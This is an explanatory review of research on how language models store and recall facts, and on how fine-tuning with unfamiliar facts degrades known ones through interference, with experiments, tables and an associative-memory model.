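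One way to test whether a model knows a fact from a passage is to ask it four questions without showing it the passage. Two questions follow the direction of the text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model counts as knowing the fact only if most of its answers to each of the four questions are right.

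In these tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23 percent.

The exact size of the gap doesn't mean much. Some of it comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it. If a model passes each test 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will appear to encode 99 percent of facts and know only 66 percent, which is close to the reported result. The encoding passage, typically about 100 words long, may also provide clues, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from it.

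GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the reverse direction was no longer harder, and most models did slightly better on it. The models can evidently recognise links that they fail to recall. Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of them, only 5 points less than for popular pages, but it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded ones, compared with 84.6 percent for popular pages.

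Rewording a question made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 statistical tests, which compared a phrasing close to the wording of the Wikipedia text with a more natural one. Overall performance can stay the same even if individual answers change, so this result does not necessarily conflict with that of Simhi and colleagues, who made models stop giving right answers by changing the prompt. Their prompts also changed more than the wording of the question.

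### What thinking recovers

Many recent models can write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps even with questions like where Oasis first played, which, unlike maths problems, have no steps to work through. By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but didn't recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts that they hadn't encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if thinking mainly helped models to guess or deduce answers.

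In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions, in two sets, up to 100 times each, and the researchers counted how many it got right at least once. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on one of them. With 100 tries a model will get some answers right by luck, especially if the answer is a year, so one right answer doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact. But reasoning also raised accuracy on a single try.

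Two further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash help explain the gain. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try was still higher than with no reasoning, at 26.2 percent compared with 20.6 on one set of questions and 55.4 compared with 45.7 on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model apparently makes some use of the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content. On the first set of questions, however, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

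In the second experiment, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. For example, when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla. When the prompt included a list of the first nine kings, which the model had produced while reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. When the prompt included filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

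The model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

### When an "unknown" fact is already in the weights

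These findings mean that a test such as SliCK can label a fact Unknown when the model has stored it but can't retrieve it. How often this happens probably depends on the model. In *Inside-Out*, the models gave no correct answer in 1,000 tries on 56 percent of questions. The probe still ranked the right answer first for some of these, which make up 7.2 percent of all questions. By that measure, about one in eight of the seemingly unknown facts was in the weights. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models had encoded most of the facts they seemed not to know, at least among facts from Wikipedia.

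Schulman's explanation of hallucination assumes that a fact is either in the model's knowledge graph or missing from it. It doesn't account for facts that the model stores but can't recall. Training on such a fact might teach the model to recall it, in which case deleting it from the SFT data would throw away a useful example. None of these studies tests whether fine-tuning on such facts does less damage than fine-tuning on facts that aren't stored in the weights.

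Post-training might also improve recall in general, without adding any facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models don't reason about trivia as well as they could unless the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for maths or code. It also showed that RL can teach models to recall their stored knowledge better. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples would hardly ever earn a reward. But if reasoning first makes that answer a little more likely, as the results in *Thinking to Recall* suggest, RL has some correct answers to reward.

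A test for knowledge should also match how people will use the model. SliCK's labels come from answers given without reasoning. If a developer uses them to choose which questions to train the model to answer with "I don't know", but the finished model reasons before answering, it will learn to decline some questions it could have answered.

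## What happens when unknown facts are mixed into the training data?

After sorting facts with SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts in a fine-tuning set while holding nearly everything else constant. Every set they gave PaLM 2-S contained 6,142 questions with short answers, drawn from 12 kinds of question in EntityQuestions, such as "Where was [X] born?" and "Who is [X] married to?". Within a set, each kind of question had the same share of Unknown facts. If half the examples were Unknown, for instance, half the birthplaces and half the spouses were too. Otherwise, a set with more Unknown facts would also have contained more birthplaces and fewer countries, because PaLM 2-S does much better on countries.

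The test questions were of the same 12 kinds but asked about different people, places and works, so memorising the training answers doesn't help with them. A test fact that was Unknown before fine-tuning nearly always stays Unknown. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, the main reason must be that it misses more facts that the base model knew. Test accuracy can therefore measure lost facts, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to invent answers, because the model answers every question.

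The researchers considered using made-up facts, which are certain to be new to the model, but decided against it. Training a model to say that Barack Obama was born in London would overwrite a fact it probably has. Facts about made-up people avoid that problem, but they leave out the more common case in which a model has some information about a real person but lacks one detail. Several later studies used made-up people and places, so their results may not fully apply to real facts.

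The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it answered every training question correctly. They call this convergence and compared it with early stopping, which means keeping the version that scored best on a separate set of development questions. That version usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

When half the training examples were Unknown, the model learned the Known ones much faster. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and its test accuracy was 43.0 percent. Over the remaining epochs it memorised the Unknown examples, and test accuracy fell to 38.8 percent.

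Models trained on sets with more Unknown examples were less accurate, however long the training lasted. This could be because Unknown examples do harm, or only because they take the place of useful Known ones in a set of fixed size. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, deletion made almost no difference. At convergence, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

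Long training does little damage by itself. A model trained on a full-sized set of only MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6 percent at early stopping and 43.2 percent after 50 epochs. Most of the late decline in the mixed sets must therefore come from fitting the Unknown examples. Developers can avoid most of this decline by stopping early or by filtering out the Unknown examples.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers recorded test accuracy after every epoch for every mixture and fitted a linear regression:

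$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted so far. If the model fits more Unknown examples, equal to 10 percent of the set (about 614 facts), the formula predicts that test accuracy will fall by 0.83 percentage points. Fitting the same number of Known examples would raise it by 0.73 points. The two counts account for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

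The straight line is only an approximation. For the half-Unknown set at convergence, the formula gives 36.4 percent, and the model scored 38.8. For a set made up entirely of Unknown facts, it gives 28.6 percent, and the model scored 25.8. The damage may therefore grow more than proportionally when most of the facts are Unknown, though two points are weak evidence for a curve. The slope is also only a correlation, because the model fits Unknown examples last and the number it has fitted rises with training time. The deletion experiment is needed to show that the examples themselves cause the damage.

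### Which facts the model loses

The researchers also trained models on one SliCK category at a time, and on a set with the categories in their natural proportions, where about a third of the facts are Unknown. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on test questions from each category. Each cell gives the early-stopping result first, then the result at convergence.

| Training facts | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
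|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

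The starkest drop was in the model trained only on Unknown facts, whose accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent between early stopping and convergence. The test has 2,464 of these questions, so the model answered about 980 fewer correctly. But a developer is unlikely to train only on Unknown facts for 50 epochs. With the natural mixture, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell by only 2.5 points.

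While the Unknown-only model was losing well-known facts, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.2 percent. The training may reshuffle how the model ranks its candidate answers. That would lower accuracy on facts whose right answer was already ranked first, but would sometimes move a lower-ranked right answer to the top, as could happen with WeaklyKnown facts.

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave a better model than training only on HighlyKnown facts, which might seem the safest way to follow Meta's principle. Overall accuracy was 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5. Nearly all the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost 10 points higher, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was only slightly lower. Apparently a model needs practice in producing facts it recalls unreliably, and it doesn't get that practice from facts it always answers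 correctly. The natural mixture did about as well with early stopping, so a developer who stops training in time doesn't need to pick out the MaybeKnown facts.

This result is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the training sets all had the same simple format and differed only in which facts they contained.

### Damage to other kinds of question

EntityQuestions has 24 kinds of question. The researchers picked 12 at random for training and dropped 5 others that were too similar to those 12. For example, they dropped "Where did [X] die?" because it is close to "Where was [X] born?". They used the remaining 7, which include "Who founded [X]?" and "Who is the author of [X]?", to test whether the damage spreads to kinds of question that weren't in the training data.

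Accuracy also fell on the 7 kinds of question that were not in the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were. In a regression on the unseen kinds, the coefficient for fitted Unknown examples was −3.0, so fitting Unknown examples equal to 10 percent of the training set corresponded to a drop of about 0.3 points.

Gekhman and colleagues take the spread as a sign that the model has learned a general habit of giving answers that have no basis in its knowledge. But a general habit should affect both groups of questions about equally, and the loss was more than twice as large on familiar kinds of question. The loss therefore also seems to depend on how closely a question resembles the training data.

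The researchers admit several limits. They tested only one model, because labelling the facts and training for 50 epochs took so much computation. The answers were only a few words long. They also left out the other tasks that developers mix in when building an assistant, because those might have added uncounted new facts. They warn that early stopping may work less well with mixed tasks, since each task may peak at a different time. In that case, filtering out the Unknown questions or replacing their answers with "I don't know" might be the better protection.

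### Obscure facts do harm even when they aren't new

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the late decline on two other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and found that it disappeared when the training data contained only well-known facts.

Fine-tuning on facts a model has already seen may also do harm if those facts were rare in pre-training. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pre-trained small models on simulated facts, some of which appeared much more often than others. Before fine-tuning, the models could recall every fact in its original format. Fine-tuning on the most common facts still gave accuracy about 10 percent higher than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap shrank with more pre-training, as the models learned the rare facts better.

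They then worked with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In their most careful comparison, they kept only questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them by how popular the subject was on Wikipedia. One half asked about popular subjects, such as the carmaker Chrysler and the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. Both halves taught the same three answers. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5 percent and the model trained on obscure ones scored 37.4 percent.

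Before fine-tuning, the model scored 20.1 percent when simply asked the questions. Training on even the obscure facts therefore helped a great deal, presumably by teaching it how to answer questions. The "harm" is that it improved less than a model trained on well-known facts. Several of the studies below make the same comparison, so a lower score in them may also reflect a smaller improvement. Gekhman and colleagues, however, measured a real loss, because the model's score fell late in a single training run.

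Ghosal and colleagues found similar gaps on three sets of ordinary questions, even though they chose the stopping point and other training settings separately for each dataset. These gaps are compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that Unknown facts are nearly neutral with early stopping, because that finding applied when Known examples were also present. When every example was Unknown, Gekhman and colleagues' model scored 37.5 percent at early stopping, 6 points below the model trained on MaybeKnown facts, which is close to the 7-point gap for obscure subjects. When Ghosal and colleagues trained on a random half of the questions, which includes some popular subjects, the model did only slightly worse than with the popular half. A moderate number of well-known facts therefore seems to give a model most of the benefit.

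Popularity is an indirect measure of what the model knows, because the model wasn't tested on each fact before training. An experiment on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, used the model's own prediction loss to measure familiarity instead and found the same pattern. Llama scored 61.4 percent after training on the most familiar questions, 58.8 percent after training on all of them, and 55.6 percent after training on the least familiar half.

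Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by a shortcut. Asked for Edwin Wallock's occupation, a model can recall something about him, or it can ignore the name and say "actor", a common answer to questions about occupations. They analysed the choice in a network with a single attention layer, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They define how strongly the network has stored the answer a for a subject s and a relation r, such as "occupation", as

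$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^{\top}W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where φ turns a token into a vector and W<sub>V</sub> is a matrix of learned weights. This quantity, which they call salience, is the support that the subject's name alone gives to the right answer. It grows with the number of times the fact appears in pre-training.

A fine-tuning step shifts attention towards whichever token better predicts the right answer. That token is the person's name when salience is high, and the part of the prompt specifying an occupation when salience is low. That part is the same in every question about occupations, so each obscure example slightly reduces the network's attention to everyone's name. The network gets a stored fact wrong once attention to the name falls below a threshold proportional to 1/S, so weakly stored facts fail first.

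The analysis predicts that training on obscure subjects should do the most damage on other obscure subjects, and it did. The two models scored about the same on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but a gap appeared among the less popular ones. Llama also paid less attention to names after training on obscure subjects. The simple network can't explain damage to kinds of question that were absent from the training data, because in this analysis the harm spreads through the wording shared by questions of one kind.

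### Wrong answers that beat right ones

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, used a setup closer to ordinary post-training. They mixed factual questions with an equal amount of general instruction data, added an explanation to each answer, and trained for only three epochs. They tested Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about medicine, history, engineering and law.

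They compared three training sets of equal size for each model and subject. The first contained questions that the base model answered correctly when shown a few examples. The second contained questions it got wrong, with the correct answers. The third paired the questions from the second set with the wrong answers the model had chosen.

Models trained on the first set beat those trained on the second by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same source and 15 points on MMLU questions in the same subject. In other subjects the advantage was 10 points according to the paper's table of results, though its text gives 14.57. More surprisingly, models trained on the wrong answers in the third set also beat those trained on the correct answers in the second, by 5 to 10 points on average.

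The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this result. In the second set, the option that the model favours is always wrong. A model could therefore reduce its training loss by learning to avoid the option it favours, which would sharply lower its score on any multiple-choice test. Some scores were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Mistral got 29 percent of MMLU history questions right after training on the second set for history, compared with 68 percent after training on the first. Gekhman and colleagues' questions had no list of options, so a model could not learn such a simple rule from them.

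In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each question in the second set, and put it in the prompt. The training answers stayed the same, but the model could now read the facts instead of supplying them from its weights. Average accuracy across three models rose from 35.6 to 42.8 percent. This agrees with the imitation argument that the problem comes from information the demonstrator has and the model lacks.

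When the researchers mixed the second and third sets in different proportions, some mixture usually scored higher than either set alone, including the one that agreed completely with the model's beliefs. The best proportion varied with the model and subject. A better guide to performance was how closely the fine-tuned model's ranking of the answer options matched the base model's. For Mistral and Llama 2 13B, the fine-tuned versions that changed their rankings least tended to score highest, though for Llama 2 7B the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant.

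### Partly known facts can do damage too

If MaybeKnown facts make the best training data, a natural next step is to train on them, sort the facts again, and repeat. Li, Fu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Gradual Learning* (2024). They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the first stage, they trained only on MaybeKnown facts. In the second, they trained on the facts that had become MaybeKnown and mixed in a fifth of those that were now HighlyKnown, to keep the model from forgetting them.

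Most of the gain in test accuracy came from the first stage, which was ordinary training on MaybeKnown facts. Qwen2's accuracy rose from 29.9 percent to 33.0 after that stage and 33.8 after the second. Llama 3's rose from 31.6 percent to 39.2 and then 39.6. Another round on Qwen2 brought no further gain.

The more informative results concern facts outside the training data. SliCK labels are partly random, so Li and colleagues also ran the test twice on an untrained model to see how many facts change category by chance. Between those two runs, no HighlyKnown fact fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. After the first stage of training, 3,192 of Qwen2's 34,426 HighlyKnown facts (about 9 percent) fell that far, even though the training left out Unknown facts. For Llama 3, the figure was about 1 percent.

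This differs from what Gekhman and colleagues found. Their model still answered 98.4 percent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly after training on MaybeKnown facts, while Qwen2 answered 85.0 percent correctly after the first stage. Their model also lost only 0.4 points overall when training continued to 50 epochs, while Qwen2 fell from 33.0 to 30.5 percent in 25 epochs. The studies differ in model, training method and learning rate, so it's hard to say which of these is responsible. But the difference between Qwen2 and Llama 3 under the same procedure suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal.

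After training, 3,091 WeaklyKnown facts and 527 Unknown ones became HighlyKnown for Qwen2, even though they weren't in the training data. No facts moved up this way in the repeat test. Li and colleagues suggest that the model infers these facts from related ones in the training data. Better recall is a simpler explanation, since models seem to store many facts they can't produce.

### Does the overall share of unknown facts matter most?

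In Gekhman and colleagues' mixed sets, every kind of question had both Known and Unknown examples. Real data may be less even, for example if a company fine-tunes a model on a catalogue of products the model has never seen. Dang, Hu and colleagues studied this case in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, then used 1,000 of those in fine-tuning and held back the other 1,000 for testing. The model had never seen the remaining 1,000 people, so the researchers could decide what was new to it instead of estimating it.

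A model fine-tuned only on familiar people gave the right birth year for 54.9 percent of the test people. When the birth-year questions asked about unfamiliar people and everything else stayed the same, accuracy fell to 25.2 percent. The same change to the other three kinds of fact lowered accuracy on them by 26 to 33 points. Accuracy on the kinds of fact whose questions had not changed fell by about 3 points at most. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9 percent to between 14.3 and 17.9 percent.

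Accuracy held up much better when the training data kept some familiar examples of the same kind of fact. As the researchers replaced more facts of one kind with unfamiliar ones, accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply as the unfamiliar ones came to dominate. When they also removed the remaining familiar examples of that kind, accuracy fell steeply even with few unfamiliar ones. They conclude that when all the examples of one kind of fact are new to the model, they do more harm than the overall share of new facts would suggest. Experiments with real facts, and with models of up to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

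Part of this drop probably comes from the model missing useful training. The model learned about these people from short biographies, and it needs training to use what it learned to answer questions. If all its birth-year examples are unfamiliar, it gets no training in recalling a birth year it has stored. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on only the other three kinds of fact.

The timing also suggests that a lack of practice, more than memorising new facts, lowered accuracy. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact was 52 percent lower, in relative terms, after one epoch and 49 percent lower after 20. The model had memorised about half of the unfamiliar facts after three epochs and nearly all of them after 20. If memorising them were the main cause, the drop should have grown, as it did for PaLM 2-S. A lack of practice would lower accuracy from the start.

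*How do language models learn facts?*, however, reports that fine-tuning a model on new invented people quickly degraded what it knew about earlier ones, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing in some of the old data only partly helped. Early stopping is a much weaker protection if a model loses old facts before it learns new ones.

Dang and colleagues also found that the order of the examples matters. They trained a model on unfamiliar people and then on familiar ones, who made up 20 percent of the data. On the held-back people, it did nearly as well as a model trained only on familiar examples, and better than one trained on the same data in random order. Accuracy recovered considerably even for a kind of fact that the final examples left out. Those examples contained nothing about the held-back people, so the missing facts must still have been in the weights when the model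 stopped producing them.

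## Why does learning a new fact damage an old one?

Fine-tuning a model on invented towns can make it get Milan's location wrong, even though the fine-tuning included nothing about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for this damage, each of which predicts a different pattern of forgetting.

One explanation is the extended imitation argument, in which a model trained to give answers it doesn't know gets into the habit of answering without relying on its knowledge. If this is right, the damage should depend on how many unknown facts are in the training data, regardless of the names of their subjects.

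Another possible explanation is a shortage of storage. A network has a fixed number of weights, and near its limit a new fact can only be stored by displacing an old one. If so, the loss should spread across all stored facts and grow with the number of new ones, again regardless of their subjects' names.

The remaining explanation is interference. If a network stores similar facts in overlapping ways, the weight changes that teach it one fact will also alter its answers about similar subjects. Learning new facts should then mainly damage old facts about similar subjects. More than one explanation could be true.

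### The size of the loss

Kaplan and colleagues used SliCK to select 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. The facts covered the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a creative work and its country of origin. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts kept out of the training data.

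The smallest model's accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93 percent in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78 percent as the model memorised the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, its accuracy ended at 96 percent. The two larger models lost 11 to 12 points compared with training on known facts alone.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less reliably. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, which were also absent from training, fell by about 21 points in the smallest model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. But training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16 percent to 5, while adding unknown facts kept it near 14. None of the three explanations predicts that reversal.

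The main loss is consistent with all three explanations, because each of the 8,000 unknown facts gives the model an answer to guess, something to store and a subject that resembles known ones.

### Bergadena against random identifiers

To separate the explanations, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts about which country a place is in, varying only the place names. In one version, they recombined tokens from real place names, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced Bergadena. In the other, they gave each place a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both versions used the same question and paired each place with a real country at random. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

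The model memorised all the new facts, whether they used name-like places or random identifiers, and still answered at least 90 percent of the known training questions correctly. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but fell 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale.

A shortage of storage can't easily explain this difference, because both versions add the same number of facts and a random identifier is no easier to store than a name. The facts also contain little information. Recording which of 200 countries is the answer takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers take about a megabyte, while the model's weights take about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each.

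The answers in the new facts had very little effect on the damage. The researchers repeated the million-fact experiment with invented country names and with random labels in place of countries. Scores fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places, whatever the answers were, and by about 4 points with random identifiers.

They then created intermediate cases by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal states for each kind of name and its states for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also trained a linear probe to tell cities from things that aren't places. The last column of the table shows how many points of held-out accuracy the model lost after fine-tuning on 10,000 facts.

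| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The researchers measured the similarity in the base model, so fine-tuning can't have created it. The similarity ranking held at every layer except the earliest, although the probe gave a clear ranking only in the last few.

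### What happens to Milan inside the network

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the network's internal states for real places that were not in the training data. They compared the middle-layer state at the last token of each name with the same state before fine-tuning. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the two states, averaged over the held-out places.

Drift reached about 5 percent in the first epoch with both random identifiers and name-like places, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11 percent with 10,000 name-like places. Penalising changes in the model's output prevents most of the loss, and it kept drift near 5 percent with name-like places.

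The real places moved away from the invented ones, and their positions relative to one another changed too. Learning to tell Bergadena from its neighbours apparently displaces the neighbours. Drift alone doesn't prove that this displacement causes the wrong answers, but the extra drift appeared only where the model lost many facts.

### How Bergadena pulls Milan towards Greece

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues model the network's store of facts as an associative memory, a matrix that returns an answer when multiplied by a representation of the subject. Each subject x has a vector k<sub>x</sub>, called its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u<sub>y</sub>. If f(x) is the stored answer for x, the memory W and the score s<sub>y</sub>(x) of each candidate answer are

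$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top},\qquad s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}\,W\,k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Because real keys overlap, looking up Milan retrieves Milan's entry and a little of the entry for every similar place. It would retrieve only Milan's entry if all the keys were at right angles to each other.

Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject x<sub>j</sub> and answer a<sub>j</sub>. One gradient step adds

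$$\Delta W_j=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and ū<sub>j</sub> is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The bracket therefore points from the model's current prediction towards the correct answer. This is a rank-one update, the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it changes a lookup only as far as that lookup's key overlaps with k<sub>x<sub>j</sub></sub>. For a held-out subject x<sub>h</sub>, the score of answer y changes by

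$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle}_{\text{answer effect}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\langle k_{x_j},\,k_{x_h}\rangle}_{\text{key overlap}}$$

Suppose Italy's score for Milan is 2 points above Greece's, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4 points. Assume Italy's score for Milan doesn't change. If the overlap between the keys for Milan and Bergadena is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 2.8 points and overtakes Italy's. If the new place is instead a random identifier with an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score for Milan rises by only 0.4 points and the model still answers Italy.

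With many new places in randomly chosen countries, the pushes on Milan go in different directions and partly cancel. Their typical size still grows with the square root of S<sub>h</sub>, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys. By the researchers' estimate, the model becomes more likely to lose a fact as this ratio gets smaller:

$$\frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}$$

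Here m<sub>h</sub> is the stored answer's margin over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. A small margin makes a fact easier to lose, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

In this model, the entry linking Milan to Italy stays in the sum, but the new entries outweigh it. A wrong answer therefore need not mean that training erased the fact. This would help explain why, in experiments by Dang and colleagues, a little late training on other familiar facts brought back facts that seemed lost.

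The derivation is considerably simplified. It treats the keys as fixed, although the drift measurements show that they move, and it assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiments reused the same countries many times. The researchers therefore claim only that it predicts which conditions do more damage, not how much.

Even the ranking is wrong in one comparison if the measured similarities are used directly in the formula. S<sub>h</sub> is the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. That is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, for a million random identifiers, and about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, for 10,000 recombined names. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Perhaps the internal states of any two names share a large common component that raises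 their cosine similarity without causing confusion. If so, the formula needs a better measure of overlap than the one in the table.

### Damage before the new facts are learned

*How do language models learn facts?* also points to interference, in a much smaller network. The researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people.

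This timing is consistent with the associative-memory model. The bracket in the update is large while the model still gets the new fact wrong and shrinks as it learns, so the largest changes come early. The researchers suggest that the early damage is so severe because, by the end of pre-training, the model makes fairly confident false predictions about people it has never seen, and training has to undo these before it can teach the right answers. If so, invented answers about new people contribute to forgetting, because correcting them takes large updates that damage what the model knows about others.

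Fine-tuning on people from the pre-training data did no such damage. In a separate run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared much more often than the rest, and the model learned only about half of the facts about the less frequent people. Fine-tuning on those people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70 percent without a rapid drop elsewhere.

The researchers reproduced the collapse in a toy network with a single hidden layer. The network learned 8,192 pairs, each linking a key, a random vector of 64 numbers, to one of 30 answers, and then trained on new pairs. No key was designed to resemble another, but small overlaps are unavoidable with so many keys in so few dimensions. Two random keys typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, many small overlaps and a low d can do as much harm as a few large overlaps. Random identifiers may therefore be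 nearly harmless only when the model has spare capacity. Storage and interference are also not fully separate, because a crowded memory has more overlap.

### Damage follows the wording of the question

In the place-name experiments, the question stayed the same and the names changed. Dang and colleagues did roughly the reverse, varying what the questions asked but forming every invented person's name the same way, by joining an English first name to a Chinese surname.

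Teaching a model unfamiliar people's birth years more than halved its accuracy on birth years but lowered its accuracy on death years only from 65.0 to 61.8 percent. If only the overlap between names mattered, accuracy on death years should have fallen further, since both answers are years. Familiar death-year questions remained in the training data and probably gave some protection. What the network looks up probably depends on the question as well as the name, but the formula leaves this out by giving each subject one key.

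The pattern was similar for real facts about capitals, occupations, headquarters and languages. When all the training facts of one kind were unknown, accuracy on that kind fell by an average of 37 percent in relative terms. It fell by 3 percent on the other three kinds and by 7 percent on a broader set of questions.

The researchers also built tasks that required a little reasoning, such as deciding whether a person's birth year is odd. They trained a model on each task using unfamiliar people, then tested it on familiar people with reworded or altered questions. For the odd-year task, one test question kept nearly the same words but asked whether the year was even. Another still asked whether the year was odd, but in long-winded language that shared few words with the original.

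| Test question compared with the trained one | Share of tokens in common | Fall in performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different meaning, different wording | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Changing the words reduced the damage far more than changing the meaning. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, too, Bergadena shares tokens with real place names, so neither study shows that similar meaning causes damage without shared tokens. One could test this with invented names that the model treats as cities but that share no tokens with the real cities in the test.

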